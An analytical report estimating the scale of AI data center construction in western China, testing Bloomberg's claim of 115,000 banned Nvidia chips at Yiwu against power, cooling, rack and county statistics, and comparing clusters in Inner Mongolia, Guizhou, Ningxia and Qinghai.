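The best-known claim about data centers in western China is Bloomberg's July 2025 report that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips in the western deserts. Satellite images can't show the make of the chips, but an analyst can estimate how large the facilities for that many chips would look from above and check whether anything that large has appeared.

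### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* draws on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. Its reporters also found a data center under construction on the outskirts of Yiwu, a county of about 42,000 people in eastern Xinjiang. They approached eight data center operators there, and all ignored the request, refused it, or agreed and then cancelled. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* (2025) lists the article under a second headline, "China Wants 115,000 Nvidia Chips to Power Data Centers in the Desert", so the same investigation can look like two in search results. Yiwu County (伊吾) is also easy to confuse with Yiwu (义乌), a much larger trading city near Shanghai.

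Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved the projects in the last quarter of 2024. The companies' investment plans named Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to Asia Business Daily's summary of the investigation, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The United States has restricted sales of both chips to China. One compound was to house about 70 percent of the computing power. By June 2025, at least seven projects were under construction or had won tenders to supply AI computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. A company can win a tender before it has built anything, so fewer than seven sites may have been under construction.

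The plan with the most published detail came from Nyocor, an energy company in Tianjin. It wanted 625 servers with eight H100s each, or 5,000 chips, starting with 250 servers. The Decoder reports that Nyocor meant to lease the first 250 to Infinigence AI, a company that sells computing as a utility. An employee of one of the largest investors in Yiwu told the reporters that DeepSeek and other AI developers had shown interest, and that the employee's company would invest about 5 billion yuan there in 2025 and 2026.

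### How many sites, and where

Some accounts give 36 data centers and others 39. The figure of 36 is probably a literal reading of Bloomberg's phrase "some three dozen." The count of approvals is 39, which fits that phrase well enough, so 39 is the number to use. *China Plans to Deploy 115,000 NVIDIA AI GPUs Across 36 Data Centers*, a post by AleksandarK on the hardware site TechPowerUp, also equates 625 servers with about 2,000 chips, but that is the chip count for Nyocor's first 250 servers.

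The 39 approvals may cover fewer than 39 sites. Several operators had projects in Yiwu, and each would probably have needed its own approval, so the Yiwu compound may account for many of the 39. Tom's Hardware instead treats the compound as a single state-owned data center and counts 38 others elsewhere.

Bloomberg did not name the compound, but it is almost certainly at Yiwu. Bloomberg's reporters went there, and Tom's Hardware and The Decoder both place the compound in or near it. Later local announcements also describe a zone at Yiwu that fits the description, with one large building and many tenants. RCR Wireless suggested that the compound might instead be in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, more than 500 kilometres to the west, because the regional government had announced a large computing center there in April 2024.

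None of these accounts names a site in Qinghai, so there is no location there to photograph.

### Doubts about the chips

Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed, or could amass, 115,000 banned Nvidia chips. The Chinese documents did not explain how the companies would get them. Readers of secondary accounts could easily miss this. For example, Asia Business Daily reported in its headline that China was securing the chips, but in the line below quoted Bloomberg as finding no evidence of that.

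The reporters spoke to more than ten people who knew about US investigations or the Chinese black market. None had heard of the building in Xinjiang, and none knew of a smuggling network that could bring more than 100,000 processors to one place. Two former senior officials in the Biden administration put the number of banned Nvidia chips in China at about 25,000, less than a third of what the compound alone would need. One of them said that was enough for a single medium-sized data center and no cause for concern.

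The officials' total of 25,000 may be too low, or may leave out chips that China bought before the rules changed. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China, and Washington later restricted it. If the report is right and both types count as banned, DeepSeek's chips would equal four-fifths of that total.

Nvidia replied that smuggling is difficult because data centers are large, complex systems, that it doesn't support or repair restricted products, and that building with smuggled older chips makes no commercial or technical sense. Nvidia had an interest in saying this because evidence of large-scale diversion could lead to tighter export rules. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export rules, had said a few weeks earlier that chip smuggling was clearly happening. Nvidia's argument is also much stronger for a cluster of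 80,000 chips, which usually needs Nvidia specialists to run well, than for a hall of 2,000.

Some Chinese operators do run restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, published by NDTV as *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns*, identified projects worth more than 23 billion yuan (3.2 billion dollars) that were designed around them, a few already in operation. Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* lists examples, including an H800 cluster that the city of Wuxi, near Shanghai, announced in March 2025, and a planned center in Gansu for about 3,072 H100s and H200s. The documents don't show whether the Gansu chips were delivered. None of the listed projects is in Xinjiang or Qinghai. The examples total only about 15 billion yuan, so the remainder could include a Xinjiang project,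 though probably not one on the scale of the Yiwu plan.

### The plan in megawatts

An H200 with its share of the surrounding equipment needs about 1.45 kW of IT power. The H100 is also a 700-watt chip, so the unknown mix of the two has little effect on this figure. Tom's Hardware reports Bloomberg's estimate that more than 14,000 servers would be required, which is consistent with 115,000 chips at eight per server.

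| | Chips | IT power | Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 115,000 | 167 MW | 201 to 234 MW |
| Yiwu compound | 80,500 | 117 MW | 140 to 164 MW |
| Nyocor, all phases | 5,000 | 7 MW | 9 to 10 MW |
| Average of 38 other sites | 900 | 1.3 MW | 1.6 to 1.8 MW |

All the chips in the plan would use about three-quarters of the 221 MW that VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab already had by spring 2026. The compound's 80,500 chips would have almost the same computing capacity as Huawei's campus at Horinger, on about two-thirds of the power. That was still a lot of computing capacity in mid-2025. Tom's Hardware notes that xAI used around 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3, then one of the most advanced models. Bloomberg itself said American sites would be far larger than the complex.

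A compound with 117 MW of IT power would be easy to see in a sharp image. At xAI's Colossus 2, analysts counted 119 air-cooled chillers for about 200 MW, so Yiwu would need about 70. With cooling towers like those at Google's site in Omaha, nine large fans would be enough. Full backup power would take about 70 diesel generators of 2 MW each. The site would also need a substation of about 150 to 200 MW, but Hami, the prefecture that includes Yiwu, has so many wind and solar farms that a large substation there would be weak evidence of a data center. Guangming Daily reports that more than 50 GW of generating capacity is connected to Hami's grid, several hundred times the compound's demand.

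The other sites would be nearly invisible in satellite images, because nine hundred chips fit in a corner of an existing building with one or two extra chillers outside. The images can therefore test the claim about Yiwu but not the claim about 39 data centers.

Tom's Hardware also mentions a large solar power tower at Yiwu. These plants are easy to recognize from above because thousands of mirrors surround the tower in rings. But a 50 MW plant of this type has operated in the county since 2019, so the tower probably predates the data center plans and isn't evidence of them.

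### What has been built at Yiwu

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of satellite images of the Yiwu compound. The known details come from local officials, a supplier and the reporters who visited.

Yu (2026) reports in Xinjiang Daily, the regional government's newspaper, that Hami has set aside 1,400 mu (about 93 hectares) for a computing zone in Yiwu. That is more land than VNET's 73 hectares in Ulanqab, but the plan includes housing and a business incubator. One computing center already there, the Tianshan Smart Valley advanced computing cluster (天山智谷先进计算集群), covers 35,000 square metres. Its planned capacity is more than 60,000 petaflops. At the end of January 2026, the zone had 17 computing companies, with 7,500 petaflops in use and 14,500 more being connected.

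The comparison with Bloomberg's figures depends on whether officials counted petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, at about one per H100, or in 8-bit, at about two. Nyocor's 625 servers contain 5,000 chips, and Baptista lists a project in Inner Mongolia that also proposes 625 servers, with H200s. Both companies probably started from a target of 5,000 petaflops and counted one per chip, the 16-bit rate. At that rate, the 7,500 petaflops in use at Yiwu equal about 7,500 H100s, or 9 percent of the 80,500 in the plan. Adding the capacity being connected would raise the share to 27 percent. If officials counted in 8-bit, both shares would be half as large.

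Envicool, which supplied the cooling, announced in July 2025 that phase two of the Yiwu cluster had gone into operation with 250 racks and 7,000 petaflops, intended for satellite remote sensing and energy exploration. Yu's figure for the whole zone six months later is only 500 petaflops higher. Either phase one was tiny and nobody added much in half a year, or the building and its cooling were ready in July and tenants filled the racks over the following months. The second is more likely, since suppliers tend to announce a project when their own part is done.

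According to Envicool, the outdoor units spray water in summer and run dry in winter, so looking for winter mist above cooling towers, which helped at Horinger, would not work at Yiwu. The units are probably much smaller than the chillers at Colossus 2. If each removed 300 kW of heat, the compound as planned would need more than 400 of them, and the 11 MW or so now in use would need about 40. Even with a large error in the capacity per unit, counting the units in one 30-centimetre image would show whether the site was nearer the plan or the official figure. The building's size would not show this, because at phase two's density all 60,000 petaflops would take only about 2,100 racks, which would easily fit inside.

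Two sets of county statistics offer an independent check. According to the Yiwu County government's *伊吾县2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), the county used 4.87 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 16.4 percent. That increase equals an average draw of 78 MW. If the compound had run all 80,500 chips at full power all year, with an average PUE of 1.2, it would have used about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours, almost twice the increase. Data centers must account for well under 78 MW of the increase, because the county's coal-processing plants also grew, and diesel output rose 28 percent. General commercial electricity use, the category most likely to include small data centers, rose by only about 6.5 MW on average. Chips that started up in December would barely show in these totals.

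Investment figures lead to a similar conclusion. Six electronics and information technology projects brought 1.17 billion yuan into the county in 2025. The Inner Mongolia project on Reuters' list has a budget of 1.5 billion yuan for 5,000 chips and the buildings that house them, or 300,000 yuan per chip. At that price, 1.17 billion yuan would cover about 3,900 chips and their buildings, and the full compound would cost about 24 billion yuan. The comparison is rough because tenants may have bought servers that the county didn't record.

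Local officials usually want to report as much computing capacity as possible, so their low figures are credible. If the chips were illegal, officials would have a reason to hide some capacity, especially after Bloomberg's article. But hiding 73,000 running H100s would mean keeping more than 100 MW of demand out of the county's electricity figures and concealing a large cooling plant that anyone could photograph by satellite for a few hundred dollars. That is possible, but it is much more likely that the project had reached about a tenth of its announced size.

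### Karamay, Tuoli, Changji and Urumqi

Yu identifies Karamay, an oil city in the north, as the largest computing site in Xinjiang, ahead of Yiwu. Karamay's cloud computing park dates from 2012 and passed 20,000 petaflops by the end of 2025. Tuoli, a county near the Kazakh border, built its computing park in two years and has 22 companies there. The last column of the table is calculated as if every chip were an H100 providing one petaflop, which is surely wrong for some of them.

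| Place | In use | Announced | IT power in use if all H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karamay | Over 20,000 petaflops, end of 2025 | Not given | 29 MW |
| Tuoli | 12,500 petaflops, early 2026 | 75,000 registered, 30,000 expected during 2026 | 18 MW |
| Yiwu | 7,500 petaflops, end of January 2026 | Over 60,000 planned | 11 MW |

Together the three places had about 40,000 petaflops, a ninth of the 363,000 that Global Times gives for Inner Mongolia in August 2026. Karamay's total may also include ordinary servers, which would raise its power use without adding AI capacity.

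Tom's Hardware repeats a Chinese government statement that by mid-2025 Xinjiang had built a 24,000-petaflop data center to serve cities such as Chongqing. It equates that capacity with 12,000 H100s. A single center of that size would have been larger than anything in the table, unless it was the Karamay park. The figure more likely covers several sites or includes capacity that didn't yet exist. The conversion uses two petaflops per chip, unlike Nyocor's apparent method, so using it would halve estimates for Xinjiang.

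Another official conversion, published by the state news agency ECNS, is that one petaflop of computing uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 100 kW. At that rate, the 7,500 petaflops at Yiwu would draw 750 MW, but the entire county, including its coal plants, uses an average of 555 MW. The ECNS figure is about 70 times too high for an H100, though it might be closer for old general-purpose servers.

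ECNS also reported in June 2026 that the Xinjiang International Integrated Computing Center was running in Changji, a city next to Urumqi. This may be the "converged" center that RCR Wireless identified as the compound in Bloomberg's report, since "integrated" and "converged" could translate the same Chinese term. No source has published its power or chip count. The Belt and Road Portal, an official Chinese site, describes servers in the northwest that answer users' requests to models based in eastern cities.

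Officials describe similar work for the whole region. Remina (2026), writing in a newspaper of the national statistics bureau, says the region is meant to serve as a backup for the national network and to host model training for eastern companies and video rendering. Chongqing's government wants access to 100,000 petaflops of AI capacity by 2027, some of it from Xinjiang.

The next large claim to check will probably concern Urumqi. Global Voices' *West-to-east energy, east-to-west computing* (2026), a critical article on the harm to Uyghurs, reports that regional officials have announced clusters in and around the city with tens of thousands of AI chips, and eventually hundreds of thousands. Two hundred thousand chips at 1.5 kW each would need 300 MW of IT power, nearly twice as much as the whole plan Bloomberg reported. Nobody has published an image analysis of Urumqi, Changji, Karamay or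 Tuoli. An analyst could buy an image of Urumqi now to record the ground before any work starts.

### Whether the chips are Nvidia's

An analyst could try to identify the chips at Yiwu by buying a satellite image, estimating the site's IT power from its cooling units, and dividing that by the official number of petaflops. An H100 needs about 1.45 kW per petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 1.9 kW, so the 7,500 petaflops in use would draw 11 MW on Nvidia chips and 14 MW on Huawei's. The difference is about a third, and Epoch AI's own power estimates are often off by more than that. Even with a perfect power estimate, the analyst would have to trust the official total and know which arithmetic it refers to.

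The rack count is slightly better evidence of the chip type. Envicool's figures work out to 28 petaflops per rack, which fits racks with three or four H100 servers each. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has about 300 petaflops across 16 racks, or 19 per rack. This suggests Nvidia chips if Envicool's total is in 16-bit arithmetic, but if it is in 8-bit, the racks would hold half as much hardware and could contain almost any chip. Envicool's figures are also rounded and come from a single supplier, so they aren't enough to identify the chip.

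Server tenders and rental contracts would be better evidence than satellite images of which chips a site uses, because they usually name the chip, and a company that rents out computing has to tell customers what they are renting. The documents would need to be dated, since builders may have changed suppliers after the 2024 approvals. The later rule on Chinese chips in government-supported data centers would apply to a state-backed compound. If officials enforced it at Yiwu, the halls that Bloomberg's reporters saw may now hold Huawei chips.

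In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing licences to sell H200s to eligible Chinese customers case by case, according to NDTV. A photograph of H200 servers at Yiwu would have been strong evidence of an export control breach in 2025, but one taken in late 2026 would be strong evidence only if someone could also show that the buyer had no licence or that the chips had arrived before the reviews began.

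## What ordinary building looks like, province by province

The computing zone at Yiwu had roughly 11 MW running in early 2026, a small amount for western China. Most of the construction is about 1,500 kilometres further east, on the grassland of Inner Mongolia, where one city's data centers draw around 900 MW. The size, speed and ownership of those projects are the baseline for judging whether a new site is unusual.

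### BloombergNEF's count

More than half of China's data center pipeline is now in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF research published on 8 September 2026 and summarised in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). The pipeline consists of projects that companies have planned or started, and BloombergNEF's analysts say the region's operating fleet is still much smaller than that of the established centers. They expect the region to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other big cities by 2028, and think it could hold a third of the country's live capacity (equipment in active use) by 2030.

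They also expect China's data centers to use 329 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 38 GW. If electricity use splits the same way as capacity, the north and northwest would draw about 12.5 GW. That estimate could be far off, because Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026), a digest that Caixin labels as AI-generated, puts the 2030 total at 700 billion kilowatt-hours. Under either forecast, a region that adds several gigawatts in four years is growing as expected.

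### Ulanqab

Ulanqab has fewer than two million people and used to be known for potatoes. Huawei visited its Chahar High-Tech Zone in 2013 to discuss a cloud data center, and Apple signed an agreement to build there in 2018. Alibaba opened its first project in 2020 and ran out of room in late 2023, when demand for AI took off. Most of the growth has come since then.

| Date | Projects signed | Investment pledged | Capacity running |
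|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 31 | 85.8 billion yuan | 14,000 petaflops |
| End of 2025 | 84 | Over 500 billion yuan | No figure found |
| August 2026 | No figure found | No figure found | 172,000 petaflops |
| October 2026 | 109 | Over 700 billion yuan | 190,000 petaflops |

The first row comes from China Daily's *31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'* (2024), the second from Caixin Global, and the third from The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. The last row comes from Zhang's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (2026), and its project count covers only the Chahar zone. The average project price has more than doubled, from 2.8 billion yuan to 6.4 billion.

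Few of the signed projects are running. In January 2024, when companies had signed 31, just over ten were in operation. A May 2025 China Daily report describes more than 50 data centers as operating, but that figure matches the number of signed projects at the time much better than the number in operation. In October 2026, officials said 22 projects were under construction in the Chahar zone, with nearly 30,000 workers.

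The rack count is more informative. According to Zhang, builders have completed 720,000 racks, and 460,000 of them (64 percent) are running. Chinese officials usually count in standard racks of 2.5 kW. If they did so here, the running racks have about 1.15 GW of IT capacity and the empty ones another 650 MW. Electricity figures from the local statistics bureau, reported by Caixin Global, support this estimate. Data services in the city used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85.2 percent from a year earlier, for an average draw of about 920 MW including cooling.

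An 85.2 percent rise means that the city's data centers used about 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2025. They used 4.3 billion in all of 2025, so consumption hardly changed in the second half and then nearly doubled. The two totals may not cover exactly the same companies. But the increase came just as VNET's campus was filling up, and the three buildings there that Epoch AI dates to the end of 2025 would explain about half of it.

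The city's total computing power is harder to reconcile with the satellite estimates. Epoch AI's figure for VNET implies about 160,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 125,000 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The city has 190,000 petaflops, of which a little over 90 percent is AI computing, so VNET alone would have nearly three-quarters of the city's AI computing on little more than a quarter of the electricity. Alibaba, which runs nearly half of the city's data centers according to Caixin Global, would share the rest with everyone else. That could be true if Alibaba's halls are full of ordinary servers or of H20s, which deliver few petaflops for the power they use. It is at least as likely that VNET's halls hold fewer or weaker chips than Epoch AI assumes.

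Pledged investment is a poor guide to pledged power. If the 700 billion yuan included chips, it would pay for less than 3 GW at Epoch AI's figure of 38 billion dollars per gigawatt. If it covered only buildings and electrical equipment, for which landlords budget around 25 to 30 billion yuan per gigawatt, it could pay for nearly 30 GW. Named projects give a better estimate. Envision plans 2 GW at its Galaxy campus, DeepSeek plans 1 GW, and Epoch AI projects 700 MW at VNET's campus. The landlord GDS wants to spend more than 30 billion yuan over five years on clusters there. BTW Media's *GDS Builds GW-Scale AI Cluster Powered by Green Energy in Ulanqab* describes them as gigawatt-scale. Counting GDS as 1 GW, these projects total about 4.7 GW, several times what all the city's data centers draw now.

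Some of that capacity will never be built. Sources put Galaxy's final size at anywhere from 800 MW to 3 GW, and Gerke's *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur* gives the highest figure. VNET's campus is part of the company's plan for 10 GW in three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036, which no customer has yet had to pay for.

Reporters who visited in 2026 confirm the crowding. Chen, in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, counted more than 30 data centers during a ten-minute drive. According to Antena 3, CNN's team saw block after block of halls with the names of Huawei, Kuaishou (a video app company) and VNET on the walls, and guards scanning workers' faces at the gates. The names help image analysts because satellite images can't identify a building's owner. None of the reporters could see how many servers were running.

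Ulanqab has more than 40 data center buildings on over 200 hectares, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Gerke. Much of that land was farmed, and CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) describes data halls replacing potato farms. This change makes Ulanqab one of the better places in western China to date the clearing of a site from free satellite images.

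### DeepSeek and Z.ai

Bloomberg reported in late July 2026 that DeepSeek was planning a 1 GW data center in Ulanqab. *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the company wants part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. In August, Caixin Global listed DeepSeek among companies that "have built" infrastructure in the city, which may refer to rented halls or be a loose summary. By September, The Star described DeepSeek as building.

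At the density VNET has planned, 1 GW would take about 100 hectares, or a square of 100 by 100 pixels on a Sentinel-2 image. Anyone comparing images from two summers would notice a change that large. It would be harder to tell whose site it is, because several companies in the same zone are clearing plots of tens of hectares. No one seems to have published an image of DeepSeek's site.

The Star also lists Z.ai among the companies building a gigawatt or more in the north and northwest. This is the closest there is to a location for the 1 GW data center that Z.ai had already powered up using only Chinese chips, according to a report covered by Tom's Hardware. A gigawatt would need about 670,000 Ascend 910Cs at 1.5 kW each, nearly two-thirds of all the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis thought could be made from TSMC's silicon. Huawei's newer chips add to the supply, but Huawei and VNET's tenant want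 them too, as do many others. More likely, Z.ai had connected the power or opened a first phase.

If both companies finish, two private AI developers would each have more power at one site than Huawei and VNET now have at their two campuses combined. A national project isn't necessary to explain either plan, because an American developer with similar ambitions would want at least as much power, and DeepSeek's timetable allows well over a year before even part of its site opens.

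### Horinger

The Horinger New Area, south of Hohhot, has 62 data center projects. They are at different stages, according to El Español, whose reporter went there, so fewer than 62 are running, though The Next Web describes them as 62 computing centers with a total capacity of 150,000 petaflops.

State-owned institutions are much more prominent here than in Ulanqab. China Mobile, Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China have sites along the same avenues, and China Daily's 2025 report also lists China Telecom and the China Meteorological Administration. These owners have their own uses for servers, such as storing bank records and forecasting the weather. Officials told El Español that more than 80 percent of the area's computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 kilometres away.

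China Mobile's intelligent computing center paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, at about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to a promotional release from the Hohhot city media center cited by The Next Web. That works out to an average of 92 MW. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026), a market-research page, puts the center's capacity at 6.7 EFLOPS, which modern AI chips could supply with 10 to 13 MW. Either the bill also covers older cloud halls on the same campus or China Mobile has added many chips since it opened the center. An analyst who measured the cooling plant and assumed that all of it served AI chips could overestimate the computing capacity several times over.

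Huawei's campus is the only one in the area with a published satellite record. Its next building, Number 6, is designed for 100,000 Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI also mentions one unconfirmed report of a second phase with as many as 50 buildings. Fifty buildings would need about 2.7 GW if they matched the average size of those finished or nearly finished. Epoch AI's images from August 2026 show one new building under construction.

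Official totals for this area are easy to add up incorrectly because officials use "Horinger" for two different places. The New Area is one district, but the national programme's Horinger Data Center Cluster also includes Ulanqab. A 2026 article in China Daily reports 273,000 petaflops of AI capacity for the wider cluster in May, and 297,000 for all of Inner Mongolia, about a seventh of China's total. By those figures, the wider cluster, the largest in the west, holds about 13 percent of the country's AI capacity, divided among dozens of owners.

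### Guizhou

Guizhou began attracting data centers in 2013, long before the AI boom, and the central government supported the effort by making Gui'an a national-level new area. Huawei, Tencent and Apple have sites there. Much of what they built stores data or runs ordinary cloud services, as Apple's center does for its Chinese customers, so a large roof in Gui'an is weaker evidence of AI chips than one built in Ulanqab in 2025.

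Reporters from the news agency AFP visited Guizhou in July 2026 and found construction continuing. Their article, which The Standard carried, says dozens of data centers have been built in the province but gives no power figures. Epoch AI's directory has no entry for Guizhou.

Raymond reports that Huawei is expanding its 480,000 square metre campus in Gui'an, "supported by 4 GW substation". A substation that large normally serves a whole district, so 4 GW isn't the campus's own demand. Raymond also reports that China Mobile is enlarging its computing center in Guiyang, the provincial capital, but gives no size. Carriers are still buying conventional servers too. In June 2026, China Telecom agreed to buy $1.7 billion worth of servers with Huawei's Kunpeng chips, which are general-purpose processors.

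Guizhou's early start has put a heavy strain on its economy. In 2024 it ranked 30th among Chinese provinces for debt relative to revenue, according to a Taiwanese research institute, and its wages have grown more slowly over the past decade than almost anywhere else in China. Guizhou therefore has a motive to announce more data centers but less money to prepare land for them, so analysts should treat its plans with some caution.

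### Ningxia and Qinghai

Zhongwei, in western Ningxia, has grown slowly. It was one of the smaller inland clusters when Sinocities mapped them in 2024, and the three state-owned carriers accounted for most of its announced projects. Some data centers do operate there, since Amazon's Chinese cloud service has run from Ningxia through a local partner since 2017.

Jinko Power, which builds solar farms, signed a framework agreement with the Zhongwei government in April 2026 for a data center with 1 GW of IT power, which would greatly change the cluster. Raymond lists three phases of 400, 300 and 300 MW, about 50,000 racks and completion in 2028. The budget is 24.5 billion yuan, or about 3.5 billion dollars, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI would expect a gigawatt to cost with chips. Jinko Power plans to rent out racks, so its tenants would have to supply the chips.

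A framework agreement commits neither side to much, and the only source here for the details is Raymond's page, which also advertises a project database. The plan is still a useful lead because 53 hectares of cleared ground near Zhongwei would be easy to find. An image bought before work begins would also show which existing halls belong to the carriers.

In Qinghai, the best-documented site is China Unicom's data center in Xining, the provincial capital. Raymond reports that it has been running since September 2024 and has nearly 23,000 Chinese chips, though elsewhere the same page says that Alibaba alone supplied more than 23,000. Even if each chip drew as much power as an Ascend 910C, the site would need only about 35 MW of IT power, less than the first building at VNET's campus.

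Hainan prefecture, south-west of Xining and not to be confused with Hainan Island, has solar farms that cover hundreds of square kilometres and are visible in any free satellite image. Officials promote it as a place for solar-powered computing. There is no reliable public figure for its computing capacity, and a small data hall beside so many panels would be hard to find without an address.

### Pledged, under construction, built and running

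The totals in the first column include projects that companies have since built. Racks are converted to power at 2.5 kW each.

| Area | Pledged | Under construction | Built | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 109 projects; about 4.7 GW in four of them | 22 projects | 720,000 racks, about 1.8 GW | 460,000 racks; average draw 920 MW in early 2026 |
| Horinger New Area | 62 projects at all stages | No reliable total; Huawei's Building 6, about 135 MW | No reliable total | 150,000 petaflops; 210 to 280 MW for the AI chips |
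| Gui'an, Guizhou | Huawei expansion, power unknown | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | 1 GW from Jinko Power | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Xining, Qinghai | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | One China Unicom site | About 23,000 chips, up to 35 MW |
| Hainan prefecture, Qinghai | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |

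The Horinger range for running power is based on 1.45 to 1.9 kW per petaflop, depending on whether the chips are Nvidia's or Huawei's. It excludes ordinary servers, so the area's real consumption must be higher.

The empty cells are mostly in provinces that foreign reporters seldom visit. Guizhou probably has several hundred megawatts running, given its dozens of centers, but nobody has published a count of the cooling units at any of them. In Inner Mongolia, pledged power is several times what is running, so a newly announced gigawatt there is unremarkable until the cooling equipment arrives.

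### What the clusters have in common

No single company dominates the west, though Alibaba comes close in Ulanqab. Even firms large enough to concentrate their chips tend to spread them out. ByteDance probably rents VNET's halls, and it is building its own campus near Datong in Shanxi, which borders Inner Mongolia, with room for 15,604 server cabinets. In August 2026 its cloud arm also signed up for new projects in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. That round of deals covered 12 planned projects worth 186 billion yuan, with the chip designer Cambricon and China Telecom also among the companies involved. Some of the projects are factories, so the total overstates the data center investment.

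The buildings look different from one owner to the next, so a repeated design usually identifies one company's buildings within a cluster. Huawei's AI halls at Horinger have cooling towers. VNET uses chillers at Bayin, and UCloud, a smaller cloud company in Ulanqab, uses air-cooled chillers that switch to cold outside air in winter. Alibaba has developed a modular design that it says cuts construction to 100 days from the usual six to twelve months. If that claim is right, an analyst who buys two images a year could see bare ground in one and a finished hall in the next.

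Owners also open their sites in phases, each on its own schedule. Huawei and VNET have brought buildings into use months apart. Jinko Power plans three phases, and a separate project in Ulanqab with 22,000 racks is due at the end of 2027, according to World Construction Network. Epoch AI notes that comparable data centers in the city, such as China Unicom's, should take at least six months per phase. A year of images of the Chahar zone would therefore show foundations, steel frames and finished roofs at the same time.

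The pace of construction depends heavily on customer demand and chip supply. Alibaba expanded in Ulanqab after it ran out of capacity. Nick Corvino of the Carnegie Endowment told CNN that chips are the largest cost of a data center and that Chinese companies don't have enough of them. The 260,000 idle racks in Ulanqab are consistent with a chip shortage, but also with a speculative property boom. CNN's report mentions worries about "ghost" data centers that local governments promoted without enough hardware or users.

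Data halls are often finished before their power lines. BloombergNEF found that in some parts of China the grid connection takes longer to build than the data center itself. At Horinger, crews were still working on the 220-kilovolt substation for China Mobile's center in late 2026. Some owners have built their own supply. Centrin Data, another landlord in Ulanqab, has a 16-kilometre line connecting its halls to 300 MW of wind turbines and solar panels. It expects to use 848 million kilowatt-hours a year from them, an average of 97 MW, but still needs the public grid when the wind drops.

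The city government is planning the same thing on a larger scale. Global Times reports that the Chahar zone will become a single power distribution area, where the government will develop wind and solar farms and share them among the data centers. The surrounding land could support about 10 GW of wind and solar, enough to generate 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of 3.4 GW, more than three times the city's expected data center consumption in 2026. New pylons and a very large substation at Ulanqab would therefore be part of a published city plan to supply many separate companies.

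## Telling a consolidated national effort from commercial building

Private companies now plan gigawatt campuses in Inner Mongolia, so a national project there would be one large building site among several. To identify it, an analyst needs thresholds well above the current scale of commercial building. The table gives four for late 2026, which are judgements based on the estimates explained below. Other analysts could reasonably choose different ones.

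| Test | Threshold | Innocent explanation | How it could miss a real project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2 GW of IT power at one site, if the chips are Chinese | A landlord with several tenants, or one rich company | Developers train one model across several smaller sites |
| Share | A quarter of the AI chips inside China, about 450,000 H100e, at one site | A state-owned carrier that rents them to customers | The state takes over halls that already exist |
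| Speed | 100 MW of new IT power a month for six months, from bare ground | Prefabricated halls and a customer in a hurry | The state builds at the normal pace |
| Pattern | Several unusual signs that don't share a cause | One large customer | The project uses ordinary-looking halls |

### Colossus 2 on Chinese chips

Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, is the largest AI data center by computing capacity, with roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has 7 percent of that capacity.

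The power needed to match it depends on the chips. Horinger uses 2.1 kW of IT power per H100e, and VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab uses 1.8 kW. Both figures rest on Epoch AI's assumption that the sites run mostly on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Colossus 2 needs less than half as much power per H100e because Nvidia's newer chips do more work per watt. The Ascend 950 seems to need far more, since Epoch AI projects that Horinger's Building 6 will add 37,000 H100e on 135 MW.

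| Chips | IT power per H100e | IT power to match Colossus 2 | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, as at Colossus 2 | 0.9 kW | 0.95 GW | Not calculated |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.45 kW | 1.6 GW | 1.1 million |
| Ascend 910C | 1.8 to 2.1 kW | 2.0 to 2.4 GW | 1.5 million |
| Ascend 950 | 3.6 kW | 4.1 GW | 2.2 million |

A rival to Colossus 2 would need at least two gigawatts if it ran on Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects the Bayin campus to reach 700 MW, about a third of that, and 388,000 H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2027.

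Huawei can't supply enough chips for a real rival yet. ChinaTalk's chip count includes about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 more in 2026, mostly with stockpiled foreign memory. Even if those figures don't overlap, they total about 1.1 million, well short of the 1.5 million a rival would need. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output across all models at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. Half of those chips are a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, which Huawei designed for the first stage of answering users' requests. The rest are better suited to training and add up to about 490,000 H100e. At that rate, Huawei would need more than two years to fill one data center the size of Colossus 2, even if all of them went there.

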